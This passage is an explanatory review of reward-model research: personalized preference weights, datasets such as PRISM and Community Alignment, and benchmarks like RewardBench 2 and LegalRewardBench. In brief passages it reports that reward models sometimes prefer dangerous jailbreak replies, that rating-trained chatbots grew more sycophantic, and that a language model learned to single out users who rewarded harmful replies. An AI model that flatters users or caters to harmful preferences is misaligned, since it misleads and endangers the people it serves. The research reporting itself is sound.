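They tested this on a public Anthropic dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They gave ordinary reward models pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something dangerous. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the dangerous reply higher in 52% of cases. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels did so in 4% of cases, but was no better than chance at recognising helpful replies. A model trained on both sets scored the dangerous reply higher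 in 25% of cases.

The models that gave each reply a range of scores let the team judge it by a pessimistic score near the bottom of that range. One version then favoured the dangerous reply in only 13% of cases, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. This works well when disagreement is a sign of danger, but on a question of taste the same caution would favour bland replies that nobody minds.

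### How much people differ

Testing this on real people requires a dataset that records who made each choice. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowd workers born in 75 countries. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects, and rated the replies on a sliding scale.

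Before the conversations, participants said what they wanted from a language model. Most agreed that replies should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. Alignment with values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26, so the answers were spread over most of the scale. Pooled feedback is a good basis for training a reward model to recognise fluent writing, but a much weaker one when people disagree about whether values should matter at all.

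Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday requests, people chose between a standard reply from a Llama model and three replies the team had prepared to reflect different values. Most requests tested one of two contrasts researchers had found in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression.

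In every country, people's positions were centred on the balanced replies but spread widely in all directions. Some of this spread must be due to chance, because each person's position on a contrast depends on only about seven choices. The 21 language models in the study were far more alike. Their English replies leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, and the region they covered contained only 41% of people's positions.

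This similarity limits what a reward model can learn. Of two users who write that they are struggling with a loss, one may want comfort that draws on their faith and the other may not. When all the candidate replies are secular, the religious user's choice gives no evidence of that preference. On average, the models produced at least one traditional reply in only 15% of sets of four. Asking a single model to write four replies with diverse values raised this to 60%.

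Zhang and colleagues then used such varied candidates to build Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The typical annotator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged the candidates for each of 2,582 prompts.

### Giving each user their own weights

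Training a separate reward model for every user would take far more choices than most people will ever make. The usual remedy is to share most of the model and personalize a small part of it:

r_u = e · V · w_u.

Here e is the list of numbers that a language model computes for the context and reply, V is a table of K directions shared by all users, and w_u is a list of K weights for user u. Multiplying e by V gives the reply a score on each direction. The user's weights determine how much each score counts.

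Suppose there are two directions, warmth and brevity. Reply A scores 2 for warmth and −1 for brevity, while reply B scores 0.5 and 1.5.

| User's weights (warmth, brevity) | Reply A | Reply B | Predicted chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 73% |
| 0.2, 1.0 | −0.6 | 1.6 | 10% |

If both kinds of user were equally common, reply B would win 58% of comparisons, so a pooled reward model would rank it higher for everyone. The personalized model gives each user the reply they prefer. It also needs little storage. If e has 4,096 numbers and K is 8, the shared table holds 32,768 numbers, and each additional user adds eight.

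In practice, the directions rarely have names such as "warmth". Training finds whichever directions best predict people's choices, and many tables V give exactly the same predictions once the weights change to match. The LoRe method requires each user's weights to be positive and add up to 1. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights, so one direction can represent both a user who likes jokes and one who dislikes them.

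### Working out a new user's weights

A new user has no weights yet. In LoRe, the developer freezes the shared directions and adjusts the weights until they fit the new user's first few choices. Many different sets of weights can fit so few choices, and LoRe produces only one set, with no record of how uncertain that estimate is.

Latent-variable methods treat a user's preferences as unknown and estimate a range for them. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) use a network that takes a user's comparisons as input and outputs a position and a margin of uncertainty, which narrows with more comparisons. The method then measures how close the user is to each of K shared profiles and gives nearer profiles more weight.

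It also makes weaker predictions when the profiles disagree:

P(A over B) = logistic(m / √(1 + πv/8)),

where m is the weighted average of the profiles' score gaps and v is their variance. If a user is halfway between a profile with a gap of 3 and another with a gap of −1, then m is 1 and v is 4. The predicted chance of choosing A is 65%, when an average gap of 1 would ordinarily give 73%. Estimating a new user's weights takes 0.6 milliseconds once the language model has read the comparisons. Methods that adjust the weights step by step need 83 to 114 milliseconds.

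In-context methods have no stored weights. The developer puts the user's earlier choices into the model's input, and the model infers the user's preferences from them. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proves that a simplified one-layer version can fail for some new users even with unlimited examples. The input shows how often a user chose each kind of reply, but that frequency levels off as preferences get stronger, and a single layer of this kind can't correct for this for every user at once. Adding the time people took to choose solved the problem, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong.

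The proof doesn't cover the much deeper models that companies use, which may be able to undo the flattening. Response times would also be messy in a real product, where someone may take a minute over an easy choice because the reply was long or the phone rang.

### Accuracy on simulated and real people

Lee and colleagues compared their method with a pooled reward model and several personalized ones. The figures are the percentage of pairs each model ordered correctly. The simulated users come from a benchmark in which each user is a weighted mix of ten existing reward models. The Reddit column uses annotators' choices between summaries. PAL is another method based on shared profiles, and VPL is an earlier latent-variable method.

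| Reward model | Simulated users | Reddit summaries | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 90.4 | 60.9 | 60.1 |
| VPL | 86.6 | 57.7 | 59.2 |
| PAL | 89.0 | 61.2 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 89.0 | 61.7 | 60.0 |
| Lee and colleagues | 95.3 | 62.9 | 61.8 |

The new method gained 4.9 percentage points over the pooled model on simulated users, but only 1.7 on the real people in PRISM. The simulated users are an easy case because their preferences are weighted sums of a few shared scores, as the method assumes. Even so, the three earlier methods did worse on these users than a model that did not distinguish between users.

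Some of a personalized model's gain over a pooled model may come from better training in general rather than from personalization. When Lee and colleagues replaced their uncertainty-adjusted loss with the standard one, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below that of the pooled model.

To test whether personal weights improve accuracy, Eldagla and colleagues split each user's weights into the population average and the user's departure from it, then removed the departures. On Community Alignment, this changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, well within the margin of error. Even users with more than 200 comparisons gained nothing from personal weights. The result was the same on PRISM. Fitting the model to the population as a whole did help, since the average weights alone were about 3 percentage points more accurate on Community Alignment than the general reward model the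 team had started from.

The method can find individual differences when they are large and consistent. For artificial users with opposite tastes, a user's own direction predicted 91% of choices, while a single shared direction predicted 52%. When the team planted a split between two groups in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. The method could still have missed differences that are weaker or that depend on the subject of the conversation.

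Eldagla and colleagues also found a bug in LoRe's published code, which stored preferred replies as plain text and rejected ones as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks. The model could pick the preferred reply by its punctuation. Fixing the bug reduced accuracy from about 98% to 59%, and LoRe's developers indicated that the bug had affected their published results.

### Asking the same people two years later

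The best evidence from real users comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to PRISM that invited 530 of the original participants back to talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model, and the second was the same model trained on everyone's PRISM ratings. The third had also learned ten small inputs specific to each participant. The fourth received a written description of the participant. The training used people's choices directly, without a separate reward model, but the comparison addresses the same question about pooled and personal data.

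On a 100-point scale, people rated the personally trained chatbot 5.8 points above the ordinary one and the pooled chatbot 4.3 points above it, so pooled data produced about three-quarters of the gain. The chatbot with a written description scored 3.6 points below the ordinary one, largely because its replies were shorter. Length also inflated the other two chatbots' leads. After the team adjusted for length, the personally trained chatbot still had a significant lead over the ordinary one, but the pooled chatbot lost much more of its lead.

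A pooled model can also personalize a little without knowing who is asking, because people with different tastes ask different things. It can learn that people who ask about scripture tend to want one kind of answer and people who ask about tax tend to want another, so personal weights add less.

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. On average, the simulated users ranked the four chatbots almost exactly as people did. But even when GPT-4o read a participant's real conversations, it picked that person's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People's ratings matched their own rankings 69% of the time. Results on simulated users are therefore a poor guide to whether a method can personalize for real users.

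### When differences between users help

Disagreement among users is a problem for a pooled reward model, but a personalized one can't learn efficiently without it. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) proves that efficient learning is possible exactly when the weights users give to different qualities together cover every direction that could change which reply is best. If everyone gave warmth and brevity equal weight, comparisons would reveal only the sum of the two. When some users care mostly about warmth and others mostly about brevity, the model can learn each one separately.

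If the condition holds, the total loss from showing people the wrong reply stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs. Otherwise, the loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions, for every learning method in the broad class that Kang considers. Kang assumes that the formula with shared directions is correct and that every request has one clearly best reply for each user.

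This may explain the weak results on real data. People clearly differ over religion, tradition and self-expression in surveys designed to test these values, but such differences may seldom decide which reply is better in ordinary conversations. Eldagla and colleagues found that the shared direction was related to qualities such as confidence, fluency and formatting, on which most people probably agree.

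### Too few choices per user

The most common objection to personalization is that users supply too little data. If someone prefers casual replies 70% of the time, five comparisons will suggest the opposite preference for about one such person in six, even when measuring only that one quality. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted weights to five comparisons from each new user, accuracy was 1.2 percentage points lower than with the population's average weights. Even 50 comparisons brought no improvement. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) tested adaptation with 50 examples from each of five simulated users, and two of the methods became less accurate after adapting.

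Researchers have proposed several ways to learn a new user's preferences from few comparisons. Lee and colleagues report that their method beat the next-best method on PRISM by 1.9 percentage points when new users supplied a single comparison, because it starts from profiles learned from other people. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) describes a system that asks each new user to make the comparisons most likely to reveal which earlier users they resemble. *PerSPL* (2026) supplements each user's few choices with a large shared pool of replies that nobody has judged.

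Products that get frequent signals from each user have more data for predicting that person's preferences. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) identified 40 annotators in the Reddit data with about 3,750 comparisons each, but limited its model to 50 from each new person to keep the test realistic. A programmer who accepts or rejects suggestions all day could supply 50 in an afternoon. The population average is the safer choice for someone who asks a chatbot two questions a week.

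### What the weights reveal

Personal weights are also personal data. If one of a user's eight weights is for a direction that separates religious from secular replies, that weight is a guess about the user's faith. The company may hold that guess without knowing it, since the directions are unlabeled.

People object less to personalization when they supply the information deliberately. Kirk and colleagues asked participants how acceptable they found six ways of personalizing a chatbot. Methods that rely on people's stated wishes or ratings averaged 74 out of 100, while those that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or demographics averaged 53. Participants rated inference from psychological traits or bodily responses lowest. They had already volunteered their opinions to researchers twice, so the general public may be warier.

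The finding supports training reward models on explicit comparisons rather than on every click and pause. Doing so also makes the shortage of data worse, because people give explicit ratings far less often than they click or pause.

### Agreeable replies and shared limits

A model that learns what one person likes may tell that person what they want to hear. In *PRISM-X*, the two chatbots trained on people's ratings were half a point more sycophantic than the others on a ten-point scale, and more inclined to act like a friend. Participants rewarded both traits. One of the two chatbots was trained on pooled ratings, so avoiding personalization doesn't remove the problem. Personal weights add the risk that the people most susceptible to flattery get the most of it.

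Harmful preferences make this problem worse. In the simulations described earlier, a language model learned to identify the 2% of users who rewarded harmful replies. A personalized reward model would provide that information directly, as a weight.

The usual answer is to personalize only within limits that apply to everyone. In best-of-N sampling, a product can first discard every candidate that fails a shared check for danger or factual error, then use the personal score to choose among the rest, so a user's weights can't restore a false claim they like. The check works best as a yes/no classifier because its cut-off means the same thing for every prompt.

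Another kind of limit restricts the weights themselves. To prevent overfitting, Eldagla and colleagues penalize weights that are far from the population's average. A stronger penalty would also keep each user's reward close to everyone else's, but it would suppress harmless tastes as much as dangerous ones.

A company might prefer to let users set their own weights for tone and length while keeping the weight on truthfulness fixed. It would need to know which direction represents truthfulness. Eldagla and colleagues tried to identify directions for six concepts by having language models write contrasting examples. Examples from two different models gave noticeably different directions for most of the concepts, and for "repetition" the two directions pointed partly against each other.

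A check that applies the same limits to every user usually learns from pooled labels too, so it still matters whose judgement those labels reflect. If most annotators marked religious consolation as inappropriate, the check would discard responses that offer it before a bereaved believer's personal weights could affect the choice. A company that wants personal weights to have an effect has to restrict the check to matters such as danger and factual error, and exclude questions of taste.

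## Testing general reward models on unfamiliar tasks

A company needs records of people's choices to train a shared check or personal weights, and a new product has none. Its developers can instead download a reward model someone else trained, usually on comparisons of chatbot replies. How useful the model's scores are depends on how closely the developers' idea of a good reply matches the one in the training data, and on whether they want to choose among finished texts or train a policy.

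### How RewardBench 2 works

The best-known tests of downloadable reward models come from the Allen Institute for AI. Its first test, RewardBench, had become too easy for the leading models, so *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder one with 1,865 prompts. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished messages that people had sent to chatbots, so developers are unlikely to have trained their models on them.

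For most prompts, the reward model scores four replies, only one of which is right, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and precise instructions such as answering without the letter "u". Malik and colleagues based the labels on correctness as far as they could, because people's overall preferences are more subjective.

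Questions in a final group, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow", have several right answers. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the right ones. Scores of 3.0 for "red", 2.6 for "green" and 1.0 for "brown" meet both conditions. If "green" scored 1.4 instead, the order would still be correct, but training would push a policy from "green" to "red" harder than from "brown" to "green".

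Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest published average, 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on staying on topic but only 66.3% on following precise instructions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model prompted to act as a judge, had a lower average of 79.5% but scored 89.8% on mathematics, against Skywork's 77.6%. A company choosing a reward model should therefore compare scores on the prompts most like its own rather than the averages.

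### Why a high rank doesn't ensure a good policy

Malik and colleagues checked whether these scores predict anything useful by having 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to each question in seven other tests, mostly of mathematics, coding, knowledge and following instructions. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. The benchmark is therefore a good guide to choosing a reward model for best-of-N sampling, at least on tasks like these.

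RewardBench 2 scores were a much poorer guide for reinforcement learning. The team trained one policy with each of 17 reward models. The policy initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, had reached 60.3. Well-matched reward models all brought the policy to about 60.3 too, although their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8% to 68.5%. Some higher-ranked reward models did considerably worse.

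Those failures occurred when the reward model and the policy started from different models, or were trained on different prompts. Even reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct worked badly for a policy built on Tulu 3, although both derive from the same original Llama model. Distribution shift is a plausible explanation, since reinforcement learning moves the policy towards text that the reward model may never have been trained on, while best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged.

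Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the score gaps, which affects how much a policy learns. With a drift penalty of 0.05, the strength used in most of these experiments, ideal training would multiply the odds of the right reply over the wrong one by 1.2 if the reward model scored it 0.01 points higher, and by 7.4 if the gap were 0.1.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to "take the recipe" of a leading reward model, meaning its data and training method, and apply it to their own starting model, though this is less convenient than downloading the finished model. The problem also appears with the original RewardBench. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top models, higher scores on that benchmark correlated with worse results after training.

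### Benchmarks since RewardBench 2

Developers now often report results from many tests. *RM-OPD* (2026), for example, reports results on eight public collections totaling 35,184 samples. The collections cover mathematics, code and safety, none of which has much in common with choosing an email subject line or a companion chatbot's reply.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) describes a test closer to the problem a new product poses. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four sound replies in different styles, then wrote a request to suit each one. One request is for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while another is for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. A good reward model should rank a different reply first when the request changes.

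The best of 24 set-ups picked the right reply 49.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a conventional reward model, scored 49.2%. The same model scored 78.4% on RewardBench 2, which also mostly offers four replies. It seems to be much better at recognising a wrong reply than at choosing which of several good replies suits the person asking.

Developers should also check whether rewording a request changes the ranking. Zhou and Li worded every request in three ways. The Skywork model ranked the four replies in the same order all three times in 58% of cases. The most accurate set-up, a large language model asked to rank all four replies at once, did so in only 16%. Language models wrote all the requests and replies, and people checked only a fifth of the tasks, so real users' requests might produce different results.

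### Judging taste

Most public preference data contains many pairs in which one reply is wrong, unsafe or off topic. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on pairs without such flaws. They had 20 language models write stories, poems, scripts, ads and other texts, and removed those with serious errors. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair was included only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point. The resulting benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese.

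Four conventional reward models averaged 52.7%, and 14 general language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%, barely better than guessing. Three reward models that reason in writing first scored 81.8%, 62.5% and 56.8% in English. Ying and colleagues report the 81.8% as the result for this type of model, though only one model reached it. OpenAI's o3, a general model that also reasons before answering, scored 48.1%.

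Some of the detailed figures deserve caution. Two conventional reward models have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, probably because of a copying error, though leaving one out raises the average by less than a point. The paper also emphasizes large swings between genres, such as 18.2% for one model on Chinese poetry and 81.8% for another. Nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one-eleventh, so they probably come from only 11 pairs, of which these two models got two and nine right.

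The main result doesn't depend on such small groups. A company with a fiction-writing app can't take a high RewardBench 2 score as evidence that a reward model predicts what its readers prefer.

### Checking claims against documents

Judging an assistant that answers from retrieved documents requires a different skill. The reward model must check whether the documents support the answer and, when they don't contain one, give a higher score to a reply that says so. *RAG-RewardBench* (2024) describes a test of 45 reward models on 1,485 pairs of such replies, in which the best model scored 78.3%.

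*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test made from 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each question came with ten passages, and in half the versions the passage containing the answer was missing. The paper also reports that 14 ordinary language models serving as reward models did only slightly better than chance on an existing test of general subjects.

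The way the team calculated those scores caused part of the problem. A language model can score a reply by adding up the logarithms of its token probabilities. These logarithms are negative, so every extra token lowers the total. At an average of −0.5 per token, a 20-token reply scores −10 and a 100-token reply scores −50. The models therefore tended to score short replies higher than complete ones. For the legal test, Franzone and colleagues used the average per token instead.

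Training on suitable pairs raised accuracy on the legal test by up to 25.6 percentage points. Models trained mainly on Victorian criminal law also improved on American legal questions, by 16.2 points on one test about housing law. The skill of checking an answer against its sources therefore seems to carry over, at least between legal systems. However, the Victorian test has only 156 pairs, and a language model labeled them.

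### A professional field

*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, from recalling a statute to drafting an indictment. Legal annotators wrote marking criteria, and a program or language model used them to score the answers. The team kept a pair only if a human annotator agreed with the result. When annotators judged a small sample again without seeing the earlier verdicts, they agreed about 79% of the time.

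Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, since replaced by newer versions, scored 86.9% with only a prompt, while the top model on RewardBench 2 scored 70.9%. Comparing that model with the same developer's version built on Alibaba's Qwen instead of Meta's Llama shows how rankings can change.

| Test | Random guessing | Skywork V2, Llama 8B | Skywork V2, Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | about 25% | 84.1% | 78.4% |
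| RMGAP, pairs | 50% | 68.0% | 70.0% |
| LegalRewardBench | 50% | 70.9% | 78.1% |

A company that chose between these two reward models by their RewardBench 2 scores would have picked the one that was worse at Chinese legal work. The legal test can't show whether the Qwen version did better because of better legal knowledge or just better Chinese comprehension.

Reference answers can help correct errors of legal knowledge. When Huang and colleagues gave the judges a reference answer for each question, Claude's accuracy rose to 91.8% and GPT-5.2's rose from 80.5% to 88.7%. The benefit was less consistent for drafting documents, where two of five judges did worse with the reference. Errors of taste can't be corrected this way because a poem has no reference answer, so a reward model that judges poems poorly needs examples of what readers like.

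Huang and colleagues also had ten of the judges pick the best of four answers to each of 100 questions from other legal tests. Without selection, the answers averaged 51.0. The answers Claude Opus 4.5 picked averaged 54.3, while those picked by the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2 averaged 51.3. With only 100 questions, a gain of 0.3 could easily be due to chance.

### Languages other than English

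Most multilingual tests use M-RewardBench, a translation of the original RewardBench into 22 languages. According to *mR3* (2025), existing reward models still do worse outside English. *CroCo* (2026) reports that newer ones, including Skywork's Qwen version, beat the models first tested on M-RewardBench, but that alone doesn't show the gap with English has closed.

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) gives more recent figures for 25 "decision models", a term that may not refer to reward models. Their accuracy was on average 3.5 percentage points lower in other languages than in English. The drop was about 2 points in German and Spanish, but 7.3 in Swahili and 7.8 in Tamil. Confidence generally fell less than accuracy, so it understated how much less reliable the models were.

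Scores can also shift from one language to another without any change in quality. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) tested automatic judges, including four reward models, on matching texts in 23 languages and found that texts in languages with less training data tended to get higher scores. A company that compared average scores might wrongly conclude that its Tamil replies were better than its English ones. For reward models trained on pairs, this shift may only reflect the arbitrary constant that training leaves in the scores for each context.

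Translated tests also don't capture differences in taste. They keep the original labels, so they can show whether a reward model still picks the reply labelled better when it is in Tamil, but not whether Tamil speakers would have chosen a different one.

### Preferences inherited from the base model

A reward model is trained from a language model and keeps some of what that model had already learned. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which reward models scored every possible one-token answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, in one word. A model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and one built on Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

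The team then compared ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. When the question was about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed.

The difference was already there in the language models underneath. Christian and colleagues measured it for each word with

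½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p),

where p is the probability that Gemma gives the word and q is the probability that Llama gives it. If p is 10% and q is 40%, the result is 0.35. If both probabilities are a hundred million times smaller, the ratio is the same but the result is almost zero, so words that neither model would write hardly count. In all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, "Freedom" had a higher value than "Love".

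More preference data reduces the gap. The team trained small Gemma- and Llama-based reward models on identical data. With 77,000 preference pairs, the difference between them narrowed during the first third of training but then persisted. Bringing the two close together took about 100,000 pairs from another dataset, and a Qwen-based model still differed from both. Few products can supply that many labels. Nextdoor, for example, had only about 50,000 pairs.

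Single words are a narrow test, and nobody has shown that this bias changes which of two customer-service replies a model prefers. But the base model can also matter for longer texts. In the experiment described earlier, equally accurate reward models built on Qwen and Llama led to policies with opposite faults.

A reward model's strengths also depend on the preference data used to train it. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two public collections of preference data and found that one helped more with safety and staying on topic, while the other helped more with factual accuracy. Combining them gave the best average score. For mathematics, the base model mattered more than the preference data, and reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat those built on Llama models ten times larger.

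### Putting the product's criteria in the input

The strongest argument for using one reward model everywhere is that developers can give it a written principle describing what they want. A customer-service company might write "prefer short answers without jargon", and a research company might ask for detail and sources. The model scores replies based on both the prompt and this principle, so the same replies can get different scores in different products.

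Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, built a reward model for this purpose. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and used 150 for training. Language models wrote replies that followed each principle to varying degrees, and four other language models ranked them. The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning to reason in writing, score all the replies and rank them. The training penalized the model more for misordering two replies of very different quality than for misordering two of similar quality.

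The team tested the model on the other 50 principles, using 1,002 rankings that two people had checked.

| Model | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, with a prompt | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| RewardAnything, without written reasoning | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, before this training | 71.3% |
| The same model, trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |
| Three conventional reward models | 63.0% to 71.4% |

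This is good evidence that a reward model can adapt to new instructions without retraining. But GPT-4.1's score is probably too high, because it was one of the four judges whose rankings became the labels. The labels are also judgments by language models and two checkers of how well replies follow a principle. They don't measure whether a product's users would be happier with those replies.

Written instructions can also correct a known bias, though they do little for a reward model that hasn't learned to use them. On the hard part of another test, RM-Bench, the wrong answer is longer or better formatted than the right one. Yu and colleagues told the reward models to put factual accuracy above presentation. RewardAnything got 84.4% right, compared with 52.6% for a popular conventional reward model given the same instruction.

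The team then trained a chatbot with RewardAnything, one detailed principle and 2,000 prompts, without collecting preferences. The principle was to refuse gently, offering alternatives, and to refuse fewer harmless requests. The chatbot improved slightly on harmless requests and gave more constructive refusals. The test did not involve users of any product, so it is unclear whether users would like the result.

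### Rubrics and reasoning

A rubric turns general criteria into a list of checks for a particular request. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of replies that are difficult to judge, for example because the worse reply is at least 1.5 times as long as the better one. People wrote a rubric for each request before seeing the replies, and most rubrics had four to six yes/no questions.

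Three conventional reward models were 47% to 50% accurate. Systems that wrote their own rubrics reached about 58%, and human-written rubrics raised accuracy by another 27 percentage points. The test pairs were chosen to mislead automatic judges, so these models would make fewer mistakes on ordinary pairs. Even so, the comparison between rubrics shows that the judges could apply good criteria much better than they could write them.

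The rubrics that models wrote themselves tended to miss requirements that the request left unstated. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks, even if nobody asks for them. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports a similar weakness in medicine, where a model's rubrics lacked the detailed clinical criteria that people had included. Giving the model example rubrics from similar questions helped somewhat. On the legal test, having judges write a rubric first made little difference to most judges' accuracy but lowered Kimi K2.5's from 80.7% to 71.8%.

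Reasoning before scoring has had mixed results too. It raised RewardAnything's score by eight points, but when Huang and colleagues turned it on for the legal test, Claude Opus 4.7 gained less than a point and Qwen3-8B lost about one. Written reasoning also takes time. Even a two-second delay shortened conversations at Chai, so a slow judge might hurt a chat product more than its better choices help.

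### Compared with a model trained on the product's own data

None of these studies compares a reward model that follows written criteria with a small one trained on the same product's user signals. The legal experiments come closest, because Huang and colleagues also trained models on about 39,000 pairs of legal answers.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 75.7% | 65.8% |
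| Prompt with reference answer | 82.3% | 71.1% |
| Trained to output a score | 73.0% | 72.6% |
| Trained to write a judgement | 79.0% | 70.8% |

Training improved the older Qwen2.5 by five to seven points, about as much as giving it a reference answer did. For the newer Qwen3, a reference answer worked better than either kind of training, and training the model to output a score made it worse. Huang and colleagues recommend prompting a strong general model.

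That advice may not apply to products with many users. The legal training labels came from GPT-5.2, which compared answers with a reference, so a strong model with the same reference could work out most of what they contained. Nextdoor's labels came from clicks, and training on them turned GPT-3.5 from a worse-than-chance judge into a useful one. A current model with well-written instructions would probably do better than GPT-3.5 did before training, but it would still lack direct evidence of what Nextdoor's readers like.

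### Preferences the makers don't know

Written criteria can contain only what the product's makers already know or believe. A reward model given "engaging" as its criterion for subject lines might well have given high scores to the ones from ChatGPT that reduced visits to Nextdoor. Chai's developers could have written that a good reply keeps the conversation going, but the model that predicted retries brought more users back.

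The makers may also know what users value without knowing how much. They can set the weight of warmth against brevity in a rubric, but only users' choices can show whether those weights are right. Some preferences are hard to put into words. An advertiser may not be able to explain why one restaurant description draws more clicks than another, but a reward model trained on millions of such pairs can predict which one will get more clicks slightly better than chance.

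Once an experiment has revealed a preference, the makers can add it to the criteria. After its first test, Nextdoor could have added a criterion that subject lines should use the neighbour's own words. But it needed clicks to discover that preference, and it would need new ones to notice if readers' tastes changed.
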